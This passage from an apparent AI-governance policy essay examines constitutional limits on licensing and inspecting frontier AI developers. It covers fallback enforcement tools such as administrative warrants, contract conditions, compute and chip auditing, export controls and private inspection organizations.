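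Developers can also challenge public disclosure as a taking of their property. California requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. Lawfare reports that xAI sued, claiming that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. Clause 6 weakens that argument because it keeps trade secrets from competitors and developers know the terms before they hand anything over.

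### If a court strikes out part of the condition

Congress should write the fallbacks into the statute and state that the other clauses survive if one fails.

| If a court rejects | The regulator could use | The disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The permanent office or standing accounts | Administrative warrants based on the yearly plan | Gaps between warrants |
| Fines for refusing records | Subpoenas, with a judge's order before any fine | Delay |
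| Control over publishing weights | Inspection and testing before release, without approval | The developer may publish a dangerous model |
| The license itself | Conditions on federal contracts or computing supply | Only some developers or activities |

The yearly plan could serve as the neutral inspection plan that a judge needs to issue an administrative warrant. Every three months, the regulator might request a warrant, without notifying the developer, that lists the sites and systems it wants to examine. *Barlow's* supports unannounced visits under a warrant, but a judge might refuse a warrant that in effect lets inspectors stay permanently. Inspectors would then have to make repeated visits, and could keep working from an office near the company.

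The second fallback changes little, since clause 8 already sends disputes to an administrative law judge. A statute could give the decision to a federal judge instead and start the fines only after the judge's order. It should still require developers to preserve records from the moment of the request, because they could otherwise delete logs before the hearing.

A federal agency that buys a model could make inspection a term of the contract. The term is easiest to defend if it limits inspectors to the model the agency uses and the systems that protect it. A demand to read everything about the developer's other products would be less connected to the purchase, and so more vulnerable under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. The developer could also avoid inspection by no longer selling to the government.

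Governments could use control over the supply of computing to reach developers that don't want government business. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let only companies that accept oversight accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips needed for frontier training. Data centers would report how they use their chips. An auditor could check the reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

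This reveals far less than access to messages, so it is easier to defend as a search but less useful for judging whether a model is safe. It also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing in a few places. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. A developer could also cite the raisin growers in *Horne* to argue that buying chips is ordinary commerce, not a special benefit the government may trade for access. The government would have to show that very large concentrations of chips pose a danger of their own.

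Export controls on chips could also support clause 11. Belfield proposes creating an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA and exporting advanced chips only to countries whose regulation the agency has certified. This would give foreign governments a reason to make their developers admit inspectors.

### If private organizations do the inspecting

Congress might prefer to send IVOs instead of government employees, but the constitutional limits would still apply. A developer consents to an evaluator's visits when it freely hires the evaluator, but not when it must admit an IVO or lose its license. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. A court would probably treat an IVO acting on government orders the same way, so clauses 4, 7 and 8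 should bind it too.

Other clauses would need changes. The regulator should choose the IVO, approve its yearly plan and pay it from the license fees. The IVO should report any refusal of access to the regulator within a day, but only the regulator should impose sanctions, because a private company shouldn't decide whether another may stay in business. The statute should forbid IVOs from selling other services to developers. It would also need its own penalties for IVO employees who leak secrets, since laws written for civil servants may not cover them.

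An IVO could match the industry's salaries more easily than a government agency could, and could start work before the agency had hired 40 residents. But it would expect a profit, so developers might not pay less. The regulator would still need most of the 20 specialists in the fee estimate. These specialists should be able to join any inspection and read the IVO's notes, because an agency that sees only finished reports would struggle to tell a careful inspection from a poor one.
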